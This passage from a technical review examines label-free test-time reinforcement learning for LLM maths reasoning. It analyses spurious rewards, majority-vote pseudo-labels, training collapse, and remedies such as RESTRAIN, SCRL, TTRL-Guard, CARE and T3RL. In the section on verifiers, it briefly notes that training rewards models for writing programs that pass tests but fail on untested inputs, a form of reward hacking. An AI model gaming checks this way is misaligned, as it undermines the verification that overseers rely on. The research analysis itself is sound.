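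*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a version of OLMo-2 on random tokens instead of questions, with an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line. Coin tosses decided the rewards. Accuracy on separate test questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, but training on the random tokens without the instruction had a sharply different outcome. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

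The training prompts contained no mathematics, so the model cannot have learned new methods or memorized answers from them. The instruction presumably brought out a way of responding that the model already had, such as reasoning step by step and finishing in the right format, and some of the random updates strengthened it. Since even a prompt with no correct answer can be useful, it is easier to see how training on wrong labels can help.

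Some researchers still attribute the gains to memorization. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) asks why a model that has already seen the test questions does not score well from the start. It hypothesizes that spurious rewards switch Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, considers the dispute unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

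### Tests that would separate the explanations

Researchers could measure the effect of formatting by giving the untrained model several prompts, including some with solved examples, and comparing its best result with the trained model's. They could also grade both models with a program that accepts the final answer in any form. If the gain disappears, the trained model has mainly learned how to present its answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines this possibility for gains outside the subject used in training.

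To check for contamination, researchers can compare a model's scores on old test questions with its scores on questions of similar subject and difficulty written after its training data ended. Comparing AIME 2024 with AIME 2025 comes close to this, although each has only 30 problems and one year's may be harder. If the model's pretraining data is public, as OLMo's is, researchers could also search it for the test questions directly.

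The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and using spurious rewards as controls. For majority voting, a control would train on the same questions but assign rewards at random, with as many rewards of 1 as the vote would give. Only if voting beat this control on new questions would the result show that the content of the labels had helped.

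If sharpening explains the gains, most of the test questions that improve should be ones where the correct answer was already the most common before training, under the model's best prompt. A large improvement on questions where a wrong answer was the most common would need another explanation. He and colleagues could also repeat their 32-question experiment with random rewards, and with 32 questions whose majority answer is correct. If scores on new questions rose equally in all three cases, the wrong labels would have done no harm at that scale, but they would have taught the model nothing that random rewards could not.

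## Trials of remedies that use only the model's own outputs

Wrong labels lead to collapse in many of the longer runs, so researchers have looked for ways to limit the damage without an answer key. Most methods either reduce the influence of doubtful labels or choose the label by a rule other than counting votes. Others keep the majority vote but try to stop training from eliminating the model's other answers.

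The votes alone don't show whether the majority is wrong, so a useful test for each method is the earlier question on which the model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time and the correct answer 15% of the time. The vote on that question is stable, so a remedy that only deals with unstable votes won't correct the error.

### Spreading the label over all the answers

In RESTRAIN, Yu and colleagues treat every answer in a group of rollouts as a possible label. The program computes the GRPO loss once for each answer, as if that answer were correct, and adds up the losses with the weights

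$$w_j=\frac{g(f_j)}{\sum_\ell g(f_\ell)}.$$

Here $f_j$ is the share of rollouts that gave answer $j$, and $g$ is a Gaussian curve that gives common answers more weight than rare ones. Its width $\sigma$ controls the size of this difference. When $\sigma$ is zero, the majority answer gets all the weight, as in ordinary voting, and when $\sigma$ is very large, all answers count equally.

Suppose that eight of 16 rollouts give the same wrong answer, four are correct, and the other four all differ. With a curve centred at a share of 1 and a width of 0.5, the wrong majority gets a weight of 0.37, the correct answer 0.20, and each of the others 0.11. Every rollout gains when its own answer serves as the label and loses when another one does, so the contributions largely cancel:

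| Answer | Rollouts | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from weighted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority | 8 | +1.00 | +0.15 |
| Correct | 4 | −1.00 | −0.14 |
| Four other answers | 1 each | −1.00 | −0.16 |

The push towards the wrong answer shrinks to about a seventh of its former size, but it does not change direction.

RESTRAIN also penalises very low agreement. If fewer than three of the 16 rollouts share the most common answer, all 16 get an advantage of −1, which makes the model less likely to repeat any of them, including a correct one. Finally, RESTRAIN gives each question a fixed weight based on how strongly the untrained model's answers agreed. Neither rule helps with the test question. Its wrong answer would have about seven of the 16 votes, too many to trigger the penalty, and the fixed weight favours questions with high agreement whether or not the majority is right.

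Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 questions from DAPO. The model's average score on six benchmarks was 38.0% before training, 42.2% after TTRL, 51.0% after RESTRAIN and 51.4% after training with true labels. On MATH-500, the TTRL run began to collapse after about 50 steps, while the RESTRAIN run stayed stable. For OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base, the average was 30.6% with TTRL, 35.8% with RESTRAIN and 39.6% with true labels.

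About two fifths of RESTRAIN's gain over TTRL for the Qwen model comes from one benchmark, the science and mathematics part of the multiple-choice exam MMLU. RESTRAIN scored 80.9% there, compared with 59.4% for TTRL and 73.7% for training on true labels. Yu and colleagues suggest that training on true labels overfits to mathematics. The model may also have learned to format its answers so that the grading program accepts them more often, which would raise the score without any new knowledge of science.

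The results depend heavily on three settings:

| Setting | Chosen value | Average at that value | Average at the nearest values tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the curve | 0.5 | 51.0% | 42.2% at 0.25, 37.0% at 1 |
| Penalty when agreement is low | 1 | 51.0% | 44.0% at 0.1, 39.1% at 2 |
| Votes below which the penalty applies | 3 | 51.0% | 42.5% at 2, 43.0% at 5 |

Changing any one of the settings to a neighbouring value removes at least four fifths of the advantage over TTRL. Yu and colleagues compared these values on the same labelled benchmarks used for the final scores. Someone with only unlabelled questions could not choose the settings this way. Such a sharp peak may also be partly due to a lucky run.

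### Withholding the label

*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method called SCRL, which gives an answer a positive label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. When one answer has 34% and another 31%, neither qualifies, so the program does not reward a lead that another sample could easily reverse.

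SCRL also labels some answers as wrong. An answer gets a negative label if it has less than 12.5% of the votes and the responses that end in it have at least the average token entropy for that question. If an answer has a positive label, the reward is its share of the votes. If it has a negative label, the reward is that share minus 0.125, and if it has no label, the reward is zero. A small extra term in the reward favours responses with low entropy.

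On the test question, the wrong answer easily passes both thresholds. Suppose the remaining 40% of the votes are split among answers with 5% each, all of which get negative labels. Without the entropy term, the rewards are 0.45 for the wrong majority, 0 for the correct answer and −0.075 for the rest. GRPO converts these into advantages of +1.10, −0.68 and −0.98. Plain voting would give +1.11 to the majority and −0.90 to everything else. SCRL doesn't label the correct answer as wrong, but a reward of zero is below the group's average, so training still makes the correct answer less probable.

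Yan and colleagues report that the negative labels were almost always accurate when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on AMC. High accuracy is easy to achieve, because an answer with few votes is usually wrong anyway. They also found that correct responses had lower entropy than incorrect ones before training, for example 0.208 against 0.288 on AIME 2024. But these are averages over a benchmark, while the rule compares responses to a single question. Part of the difference may come from easy questions, on which models tend to be more certain and more often right.

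For Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 votes per question, SCRL raised the average on five benchmarks from TTRL's 41.6% to 49.3%. Most of the improvement comes from Minerva, a set of physics-based mathematics problems, where TTRL's accuracy collapsed after reaching 14.5%, while SCRL's reached 41.6%. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was only 2.8 points, or 1.9 with 64 votes.

The smaller Qwen2.5-3B gained only 1.6 points on average with 32 votes and 0.7 with 64, and on Minerva it did worse than with TTRL. Yan and colleagues think the thresholds were too strict for this model on Minerva. The model lacked the physics knowledge, and correct answers that differed slightly in form or rounding split the vote, so few questions got a positive label.

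Part of SCRL's benefit comes from preserving correct answers that the model could already produce. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025 and measured pass@16 on AMC, the share of questions solved at least once in 16 attempts. The untrained model scored 67.5%, the model trained with TTRL 54.2%, and the one trained with SCRL 60.2%. SCRL therefore lowered the score by about half as much as TTRL did.

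### Smaller updates when the vote is unstable

Wang and colleagues designed PC-Dr.DPO to address only finite-rollout variation. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses by raising the probability of the response marked as better relative to the other. Without an answer key, a response that ends in the pseudo-label is marked as better.

The program forms eight pairs per question and weights them according to the model's current preferences. If $\nu_i$ is the model's current preference for the better response in pair $i$, measured against a reference model, the weight is

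$$w_i\propto \nu_i^{1/\beta},\qquad \beta = 2\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the share of rollouts that agree with the majority. Low agreement makes $\beta$ small, which concentrates the weight on pairs that the model already ranks in line with the label. Such pairs have little left to teach, so the update becomes smaller.

The published equations suggest that this effect is weak. Wang and colleagues use the model from the start of each step as the reference. The model and its reference are therefore identical at first, so $\nu_i$ is one half for every pair and all the weights are equal at any level of agreement. The weights can differ only after the model has changed. If $\nu_i$ is then 0.55 for one pair and 0.45 for another, the weighted average of $1-\nu_i$, which limits the size of the update, is only about 1.5% smaller at 25% agreement than at 100%.

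In their experiment, the difference was larger. With a constant $\beta$, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 42.0% on AMC and 72.3% on MATH-500, compared with 45.8% and 73.3% for the full method. Variation between runs could account for part of the difference, especially on AMC, which has only 83 problems.

Two other parts of PC-Dr.DPO tend to reinforce whatever the model already prefers. One is how it chooses labels. From the second step on, it scores each response by how much the last update raised its probability, adds up the scores for each answer and picks the answer with the highest total, instead of simply taking the most common one. An answer that training has just made more likely therefore has an advantage in the next selection, even if it is wrong.

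The other part is a cache that stores a question's rollouts the first time they all agree. If a later vote picks a different answer, the model trains on the stored responses instead. This helps keep the model from forgetting a correct answer, and it raised the final score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%. But if the rollouts first agreed on a wrong answer, the cache would train the model on that answer even after the vote had moved to the correct one.

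Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three competing methods, including TTRL, in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. In their results, those 24 consist of 18 wins, four ties and two cases in which every method collapsed, including PC-Dr.DPO. It never beat TTRL on AIME 2025. In its favour, they used the last checkpoint of every run instead of the best one, so a method that improved and then collapsed got no credit for its peak.

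The largest gains again came in runs where TTRL failed. On 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 39.5% before training, 10.9% after TTRL and 45.3% after PC-Dr.DPO. Every method failed on two combinations of model and benchmark, one of which was the same model on AIME 2025. In the run that Wang and colleagues show, agreement rose towards 100% although label accuracy was close to zero, and the model's accuracy ended at zero.

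### TTRL-Guard and the flip rate

TTRL-Guard, the method that Lin and colleagues propose against the loss of correct answers, relies on the flip rate, which measures how often a question's label has changed in recent steps. Their paper contains two opposite descriptions of what the method does with this number. In the abstract, Lin and colleagues write that it reduces the weight of at-risk updates as the flip rate declines. In the method section, the main factor in the weight is

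$$\alpha = 1-0.5\,\text{FR},$$

which falls when the flip rate rises. A question whose label changed in three of the last five steps gets a factor of 0.7, and a question with a settled label gets the full 1. The introduction and the appendix both agree with the formula. They describe a reduction while labels are unstable, followed by a separate mechanism for questions that have settled. The formula is therefore the better guide, and the wording of the abstract is probably a mistake.

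The weight's effect also depends on where the program applies it. Lin and colleagues first introduce it as a multiplier on the reward, which would have no effect with GRPO. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying every reward by 0.7 shrinks both equally and leaves the advantages unchanged. Their final objective multiplies the whole loss for the question by the weight, which reduces that question's influence compared with other questions.

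A separate mechanism skips updates on questions whose flip rate once exceeded 0.3 and whose recent agreement averages more than 50%. It skips each of these questions with a probability of 70%, up to a quarter of the questions per step. A third mechanism gives a small reward to losing answers with at least eight of 32 votes while the flip rate is above 0.3.

Almost none of this affects the test question. The wrong answer has always had a clear lead, so the flip rate stays near zero, and the program never skips the question or rewards losing answers. Even if it did reward them, the correct answer would have about five votes of 32, fewer than the eight it needs. If the wrong answer later rises above 60% without ever having had a close rival, another rule lowers the question's weight to 0.85, but the same reduction applies to questions that the model has always answered correctly.

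TTRL-Guard did better on questions whose outcome was open. When Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the share of questions that got worse, including marginal cases, was 60.2% with TTRL and 28.0% with TTRL-Guard. The share that the model solved throughout training rose from 2.8% to 32.0%. The reported pass@1 rose much less, from 52.1% to 57.3%. If the TTRL run collapsed late in training, as the earlier figures suggest, much of the difference in these shares may come from TTRL-Guard delaying or preventing that collapse.

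Across four benchmarks, TTRL-Guard outperformed TTRL by an average of 5.1 points for Llama, 3.2 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 2.1 for Qwen3-4B. It also cut the time per step by 29% for the 7-billion-parameter model because it skips some updates, but each step took 4% longer for the smaller Llama model.

### Confidence and self-review

Some methods try to choose a better label instead of reducing the influence of a doubtful one. SCOPE weights votes by the model's confidence in the steps of each response, and SR-TTRL has the model review its candidate answers.

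Any weighted vote must meet the same condition to overturn a majority. If the wrong answer has three times as many votes as the correct one, as in the test question, the average correct response must carry more than three times the weight of the average wrong one.

The entropy measurements by Yan and colleagues suggest how much weighting votes by the model's own certainty could help. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average entropy of incorrect responses ranged from 1.11 times that of correct ones on MATH-500 to 1.38 times on AIME 2024. Weighting responses by the inverse of their entropy would make correct ones count roughly 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as incorrect ones. That could overturn a wrong answer's lead of 34% to 31%, but not one of 45% to 15%. SCOPE's step-by-step confidence may separate correct from incorrect responses better than an average over all tokens. But Tan and colleagues found that signals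 based on token probabilities worked much worse on errors that a model repeats, which are the ones that produce stable wrong majorities.

Lin and colleagues tested SCOPE alongside their own method, TTRL-Guard. SCOPE's average across four benchmarks was higher than TTRL's for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (29.6% versus 24.1%) and Qwen3-4B (59.5% versus 57.6%), but slightly lower for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (42.0% versus 42.3%). SCOPE narrowly beat TTRL-Guard on the Llama model, mainly because it scored 61.7% on MATH-500. Lin and colleagues attribute this to greater reliability on questions that the model could already solve.

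A review has to meet the same threshold. Suppose the model accepts a correct answer 90% of the time and the wrong majority answer 40% of the time, and the program multiplies each answer's votes by its acceptance rate. The wrong answer still wins, with a weighted vote of 18% to 13.5%. The correct answer wins only if the model accepts the wrong answer less than 30% of the time.

Whether a reviewer can be that discerning depends on the question. Checking a solution to an equation by substitution is often easier than finding it. In such cases the review involves a different calculation and can expose an error that most of the rollouts share. But if a problem asks how many arrangements are possible, there may be no check easier than counting them again. The reviewer also has the same parameters as the solver and reads the same question, so if the model misunderstands a condition when solving the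 problem, it will probably misunderstand it again when reviewing the answer.

### Paraphrases and slower copies

Self-Harmony and one form of Co-rewarding rephrase the question and look for answers that agree across the different wordings, on the theory that a correct answer should stay the same when the wording changes, while an accidental error might not.

Paraphrases provide more varied evidence than extra rollouts from one prompt, and they may remove an error caused by an awkward phrase. But there is no reason to expect rewording to fix an error caused by a missing fact or an unsuitable method. If the model writes the paraphrases itself, it may build its misreading of the question into them. It could also change the problem by accident, so that the two versions have different correct answers.

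Even a helpful paraphrase may not be enough. If the program averages the shares from both wordings, the correct answer, which trails by 30 points on the test question, must lead by more than 30 points on the paraphrase to become the label. Suppose the correct answer gets 35% on the paraphrase and the wrong one gets 25%. The averages are then 25% for the correct answer and 35% for the wrong one, so the wrong answer still becomes the label.

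Wang and colleagues' comparison included Co-Reward, which appears to be an earlier version of Co-rewarding. It scored below TTRL in 23 of the 30 combinations and above it in two. This is a poor result for agreement between different views of a question, but Wang and colleagues are a rival group and used their own training settings, which may not show the method at its best. A more direct test would take questions with known answers that the majority gets wrong, and count how often paraphrasing the question makes the majority correct. If it seldom does, better training settings won't help much.

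In another form of Co-rewarding, the labels come from a copy of the model that changes more slowly than the model being trained. The copy starts with the same errors, so its labels aren't an independent check. But because the labels lag behind, if the model begins to give the same answer to every question, they will still favor the old answers for a while, and the model will get less reward for the shortcut.

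The best available comparison is with the fixed-label version of SRT, in which labels never change. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with 14,000 DAPO questions, fixed labels gave slightly better averages than TTRL, at 43.1% against 42.2% for Qwen3-4B-Base and 32.8% against 30.6% for OctoThinker. They found a clearer effect for RESTRAIN's question weights. Training collapsed at around step 100 when the program recomputed these weights from the changing model, but continued to improve when the weights came from the untrained model. Slowly changing signals can therefore make training more stable, but neither fixed nor lagging labels correct a majority that was wrong from the start.

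### Keeping other answers alive

EVOL-RL keeps the majority vote as the basis of the reward and adds a reward for novelty, which is meant to keep responses varied so that better answers can still appear. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, examine how strong such an incentive has to be. They use *exploration* to mean any term in the reward or loss that keeps probability spread over many answers.

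Their simplest model has one question with $n$ possible answers. A rollout's reward is the probability that another rollout agrees with it, and a second term of strength $c$ pulls all the answers towards equal probability. They derive two thresholds:

- If $c$ is below $1/n$, only states in which one answer dominates are stable. From almost any starting point, the answer with the highest initial probability takes over.
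- If $c$ is above $\frac{n}{4(n-1)}$, the model always ends with equal probabilities for all the answers.

With ten possible answers, the thresholds are 0.10 and about 0.28. Between them, the result depends on the starting point. If the leading answer starts with a share $M$ below one half, and the others are equally likely, exploration prevents a takeover when

$$c>\frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M).$$

A leading answer with a 20% share requires a strength of about 0.18, and one with 40% requires about 0.27. Prevention therefore requires the least strength early in training, before any answer has a large lead. These values do not apply to other rewards. For a majority-vote reward with 16 rollouts and no division by the standard deviation, Hwang and Hwang calculate thresholds of 0.363 and 0.766 for ten answers.

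They also prove that if the exploration term treats all answers alike, the order of the answers' probabilities never changes. For the correct answer to overtake a wrong one, the two would first have to become equally probable, and from then on they would receive identical updates and stay equal. This kind of exploration can keep the correct answer among the rollouts but cannot correct a wrong majority. The proof covers the average update on a single question, so sampling noise or updates on other questions could still change the order in a real model.

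A bonus for rare answers works in a similar way. Near collapse, a typical mixed group has one rollout that disagrees with the other $G-1$. Suppose the bonus is $c$ times the negative logarithm of the answer's share of the group. The lone rollout then gets $c\log G$, while each of the others gets a reward of 1 plus $c\log\frac{G}{G-1}$. The lone rollout comes out ahead if

$$c>\frac{1}{\log(G-1)},$$

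which is the threshold that Hwang and Hwang report. It is about 0.37 for groups of 16 and 0.24 for groups of 64. These values apply if the program adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If it adds the bonus afterwards, the coefficient has to be about two to three times as large. In a nearly unanimous group the standard deviation is small, so the division enlarges the reward for agreement but leaves a later bonus unchanged. The same coefficient can therefore prevent collapse in one implementation and fail in another.

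Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500. When added before the division, the bonus prevented collapse, kept more correct answers among the rollouts and raised pass@32. But it lowered pass@1 compared with TTRL, because it works against the sharpening that raises that score on questions with a correct majority.

Of the remedies considered here, only exploration can reliably keep the correct answer to the test question at close to 15% of the rollouts or more. It does not show which of the surviving answers is correct. A novelty reward based on the reasoning might not even preserve the correct answer, since the model could also earn it with new arguments for the same wrong answer.

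### Gains of two or three questions

Several of these methods show their largest relative gains on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems:

| Method and model | TTRL | With the remedy | Difference in problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESTRAIN, Qwen3-4B-Base | 8.3% | 17.9% | +2.9 |
| RESTRAIN, OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base | 2.7% | 6.5% | +1.1 |
| SCRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 32 votes | 16.8% | 26.9% | +3.0 |
| SCRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 64 votes | 19.0% | 22.8% | +1.1 |
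| PC-Dr.DPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.4% | 13.3% | −1.2 |
| PC-Dr.DPO, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 15.2% | 13.3% | −0.6 |
| TTRL-Guard, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.6% | 24.1% | +2.6 |
| TTRL-Guard, Qwen3-4B | 33.3% | 36.2% | +0.9 |

The 140.7% improvement that Yu and colleagues advertise is the OctoThinker result in the second row, a gain of about one problem. Their appendix gives 8.5% for the same model and benchmark, so the two versions of the result differ by more than half the gain.

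Lin and colleagues report a relative improvement of 54%, from 15.6% to 24.1%. They sampled four responses to each problem and averaged five runs, so each score is based on 600 responses. If those responses were independent, the standard error of a score near 20% would be about 1.6 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain an 8.5-point difference. But responses to the same problem from the same trained model are not independent, and they don't report how much the five runs differed.

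More runs on the same 30 problems would not show whether the gain extends to other problems. By Lin and colleagues' count, the number of problems the model solved reliably throughout training rose from four to six. Even if three problems improved and none got worse, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided, in either direction, a quarter of the time.

The two SCRL runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B also suggest how uncertain the results are. Doubling the votes should make the labels more stable, and TTRL's score did rise, but SCRL's fell by 4.1 points. Several of the gains in the table are no larger than that drop.

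The choice of settings adds to the problem. Yan and colleagues compared SCRL's thresholds on AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500, three of the benchmarks they also used for their main results. For TTRL-Guard, changing the flip-rate threshold moved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MATH-500 score by up to 2.5 points, while the full method beat TTRL by only 1.0 point on that benchmark. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that settings tuned on one dataset may do worse on another, and a user without labels could not check this directly.

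## Trials of remedies that bring in outside information

An outside signal can contradict a confident majority. On the test question, where 45% of rollouts give the same wrong answer and 15% give the correct one, GRPO with a true label gives each correct rollout an advantage of about +2.38 and every other rollout about −0.42. The update therefore favours the correct answer, whereas most methods that use only the model's own outputs could at best weaken the push towards the wrong one. The signal can come from a person who supplies the answer, a program that recomputes it, or the task itself if answers are easy to check.

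### Buying labels for a fifth of the questions

Wang and colleagues, whose *When Self-Belief Misleads* includes the masked-label comparison, also propose CARE, a method that obtains true labels for some questions during training. They allowed true labels for 20% of the questions in each step, or about 13 out of 64. On DAPO, that comes to about 3,480 labels per pass and 6,960 over the two passes of a run. If the second pass selects different questions from the first, up to 40% of the set gets a true label.

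To decide which labels are worth buying, they compare the advantages that GRPO would compute from the true label, $A$, with those from the vote, $\tilde A$. The distance between them is the *corrective advantage gap*:

$$\text{CAG}=\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_2$$

The gap is zero when the vote is right. It is also zero when all the rollouts agree on a wrong answer, because every advantage is then zero with either label. Between these extremes, it depends on how many rollouts are correct. The table shows the gap when five of eight rollouts give the same wrong answer:

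| Correct rollouts among the other three | Gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 4.88 |
| 2 | 5.28 |
| 3 | 5.66 |

The measure therefore favours questions on which the correct answer lost the vote but still appeared often. This makes sense because a true label can only reinforce a correct answer that some rollout has given. On the test question, there is a 27% chance that none of eight rollouts is correct. Obtaining the true label would then stop training from reinforcing the wrong answer, but there would be no correct answer to reinforce.

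Computing the gap requires the true label, so CARE has to estimate the gap before buying a label. It uses two small neural networks, whose inputs include how the votes split, the lengths of the responses and the model's internal activations. The first network estimates the chance that the vote is right. In most of the mathematics runs, CARE kept the voted labels for the 25% of questions with the highest estimates, giving less weight to those with lower estimates. For the remaining questions, the second network predicts how many of the losing rollouts are correct, which determines the expected gap. CARE buys labels for the questions where the expected gap is largest and leaves the rest of this group out of the update.

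Both networks learn from the labels that CARE buys. After a warm-up period, CARE never buys a label for a question whose majority answer the first network rates as reliable. So if that network learns to rate a certain kind of wrong majority answer as reliable, no label bought after the warm-up will directly expose the mistake.

These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks after training on DAPO:

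| Model | No true labels (TTRL) | 20% chosen at random | 20% chosen by CARE | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 26.3% | 26.2% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

CARE closed between 55% and 100% of the gap between voting and full labels, while buying labels for randomly chosen questions made almost no difference. Random buying wastes money on questions where the vote was already right. For example, if 40% of the votes are wrong, buying correct labels for a random fifth of the questions still leaves 32% wrong.

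The comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing different questions, however, because the random method trained on voted labels for the other 80%, while CARE discarded most of the doubtful ones. Discarding appears to matter a great deal. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the questions with true labels, random choice and the other selection methods all did better than when they also used the remaining voted labels. Discarding also explains why CARE beat a version that selected questions by their exact gap and averaged 39.5% with the 8-billion-parameter model. That version had better information about which questions needed true labels, but it kept the voted labels for the rest.

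The benefit was much larger on the puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. Averaged over puzzles with three to eight people, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 12.4% before training, 9.4% after TTRL, 10.5% with random labels, 91.0% with CARE and 92.7% with full labels. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 21.0% with CARE, about the same as the 20.9% with full labels. The researchers had set its share of trusted votes to zero, so after the warm-up it trained only on purchased labels, and its benefit came entirely from those true labels.

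The 1.7-billion-parameter model matched its full-label performance on mathematics with a 40% label budget and exceeded it with an 80% budget. The result at 80% could reflect chance or the removal of unhelpful questions. All these experiments simulated the label purchases, since DAPO comes with an answer key. Real labels might cost more than the average for the set, because CARE targets questions that the model gets wrong, and those may also be hard for people to answer.

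### Giving extra votes to answers that a program confirms

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) use code to change how TTRL counts votes. Their method, T3RL, labels a question in four steps:

1. The model being trained produces 64 rollouts.
2. For each rollout, a second model, the *verifier*, reads the question and the proposed solution and writes a short Python program to recompute the answer.
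3. An interpreter runs the program. If the result equals the rollout's answer, the rollout counts as five votes in the main setting. Otherwise it counts as one.
4. The answer with the most votes becomes the label, and training continues as in TTRL.

The verifier in the main experiments was a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters. T3RL beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks, and the average gain for each model was between 1.5 and 2.9 points. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 73.0% on MATH-500 with TTRL and 74.6% with T3RL, with standard deviations above three points. But 15 gains out of 15 would be unlikely if the method had no effect.

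The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where the same model improved from 15.8% to 20.8%, or by one and a half problems. On MATH-500, its results by difficulty were:

| Level | Before training | TTRL | T3RL | Gain over TTRL in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 95.0% | 95.2% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 33.0% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 36.3% | 85.0% | 87.3% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 69.7% | 72.0% | 2.3 |
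| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 47.0% | 49.0% | 2.0 |

The TTRL scores are higher than those Zuo and colleagues reported for this model, probably because they trained on each level separately. Liao and colleagues say T3RL's advantage grows with difficulty, which is true of the relative gain. The gain in points is close to zero on the two easiest levels, where there are few wrong majorities to correct, and roughly constant on the other three.

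Weighted votes changed the label on 12.9% of questions in MATH-500, 10.8% in AMC and only 5.4% in AIME 2024. But even the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B started TTRL with mostly wrong labels on AIME 2024, so the tool must have left most of the wrong labels on these hardest questions unchanged.

The size of the extra vote helps explain this. A confirmed rollout counts five times as much as an unconfirmed one, so an answer with more than five times as many votes as the correct one always wins. In practice a smaller lead is enough, because the verifier judged only 73.2% of rollouts correctly. If it were equally reliable on correct and wrong rollouts, a correct one would count as 3.9 votes on average and a wrong one as 2.1. That would overturn a lead of 34% to 31%, but the wrong answer would still win on the test question. Counting confirmed rollouts twice instead of five times changed accuracy by at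 most 0.4 points, even though a double vote can never overturn a lead of more than two to one, so most of the benefit seems to come from close votes.

Only part of the benefit came from running code. On AIME 2024, using the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier's judgment without a program raised the score from 15.8% to 18.3%, and running the code added another 2.5 points. The improvement probably did not come from the verifier's knowledge of competition mathematics, since the verifier alone scores only 1.7% on AIME. T3RL still beat TTRL when the model being trained wrote its own checking programs, though the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B shrank to 0.9 points.

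### What a program can check in a solution

A program can reliably do the computational parts of a solution, such as multiplying large numbers, substituting a proposed root into an equation, simplifying an expression or counting the cases in a finite list. It is less useful for a geometric argument that depends on a diagram, or for a claim about infinitely many numbers, since testing a thousand of them proves nothing about the rest. Confirming the final answer with a program also doesn't show that the reasoning was sound.

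Most importantly, running a program can't show that the program matches the question. Suppose a problem asks how many three-digit numbers have at least two equal digits. A correct loop over the 900 candidates returns 252. If the verifier codes the condition as "exactly two", the loop returns 243 and the interpreter raises no error.

The damage depends on whether the rollouts contain the same misreading. If none of them answers 243, no rollout gets extra votes, and the label is the same as in an ordinary vote. If the majority wrongly answers 243, each of those rollouts counts five times and each correct one counts once. On a question that splits like the test question, the ratio of wrong to correct votes grows from 3:1 to 15:1. The verifier can pick up the misreading from the proposed solution, which it sees and may use as a hint, even though its instructions tell it not to assume that the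 solution is correct.

A verifier with 0.5 billion parameters was too weak to be useful. Its programs often just printed the solution's answer without calculating anything, and others failed to run. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, T3RL with this verifier did worse than TTRL on all three benchmarks, for example 32.0% against 34.6% on MATH-500. A program that copies a rollout's answer confirms it whether or not it is right. This would not change the vote if it happened to every rollout, but it adds noise if it happens to only some of them.

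Liao and colleagues also tried a different tool, Z3, on two-person puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. Z3 is a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all hold, and the verifier translated each puzzle into such constraints. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 52.1% before training, 48.6% after TTRL and 78.5% after T3RL. However, Z3 can solve such a puzzle outright once it has been translated correctly. Much of the verification in T3RL similarly consists of a program solving the problem again by a more reliable method, which is possible only when such a method exists.

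### When checking is easier than solving

For some tasks, checking an answer is much simpler than finding one. In Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, one solution is 3 × 7 + 5. Four numbers can be combined in up to 7,680 ways using the four basic operations, but checking a proposed expression takes only three operations. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an exact checker that tests whether the response has the right format, uses every number exactly once and reaches the target. The checker requires neither a vote nor an answer key, and it accepts a correct solution even if only one rollout in a hundred produces it.

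He and colleagues give several other examples. Finding an integral can be hard, but a program can test a proposed one numerically at a few points. Running a program against a set of tests is easier than writing the program. A proof can take years to find, but Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, can verify it in seconds.

These checks can also miss errors. A program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, and training rewards the model for writing such programs. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone has to check that the statement matches the original question. T3RL has the same risk of a wrong translation, but with Lean a person can check the statement once and rely on it for every attempt.

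### The Countdown experiment

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. They compared three rewards: self-verification, an exact checker, and trajectory-level entropy, a certainty-based reward. Both models were more accurate when trained with self-verification than with trajectory-level entropy.

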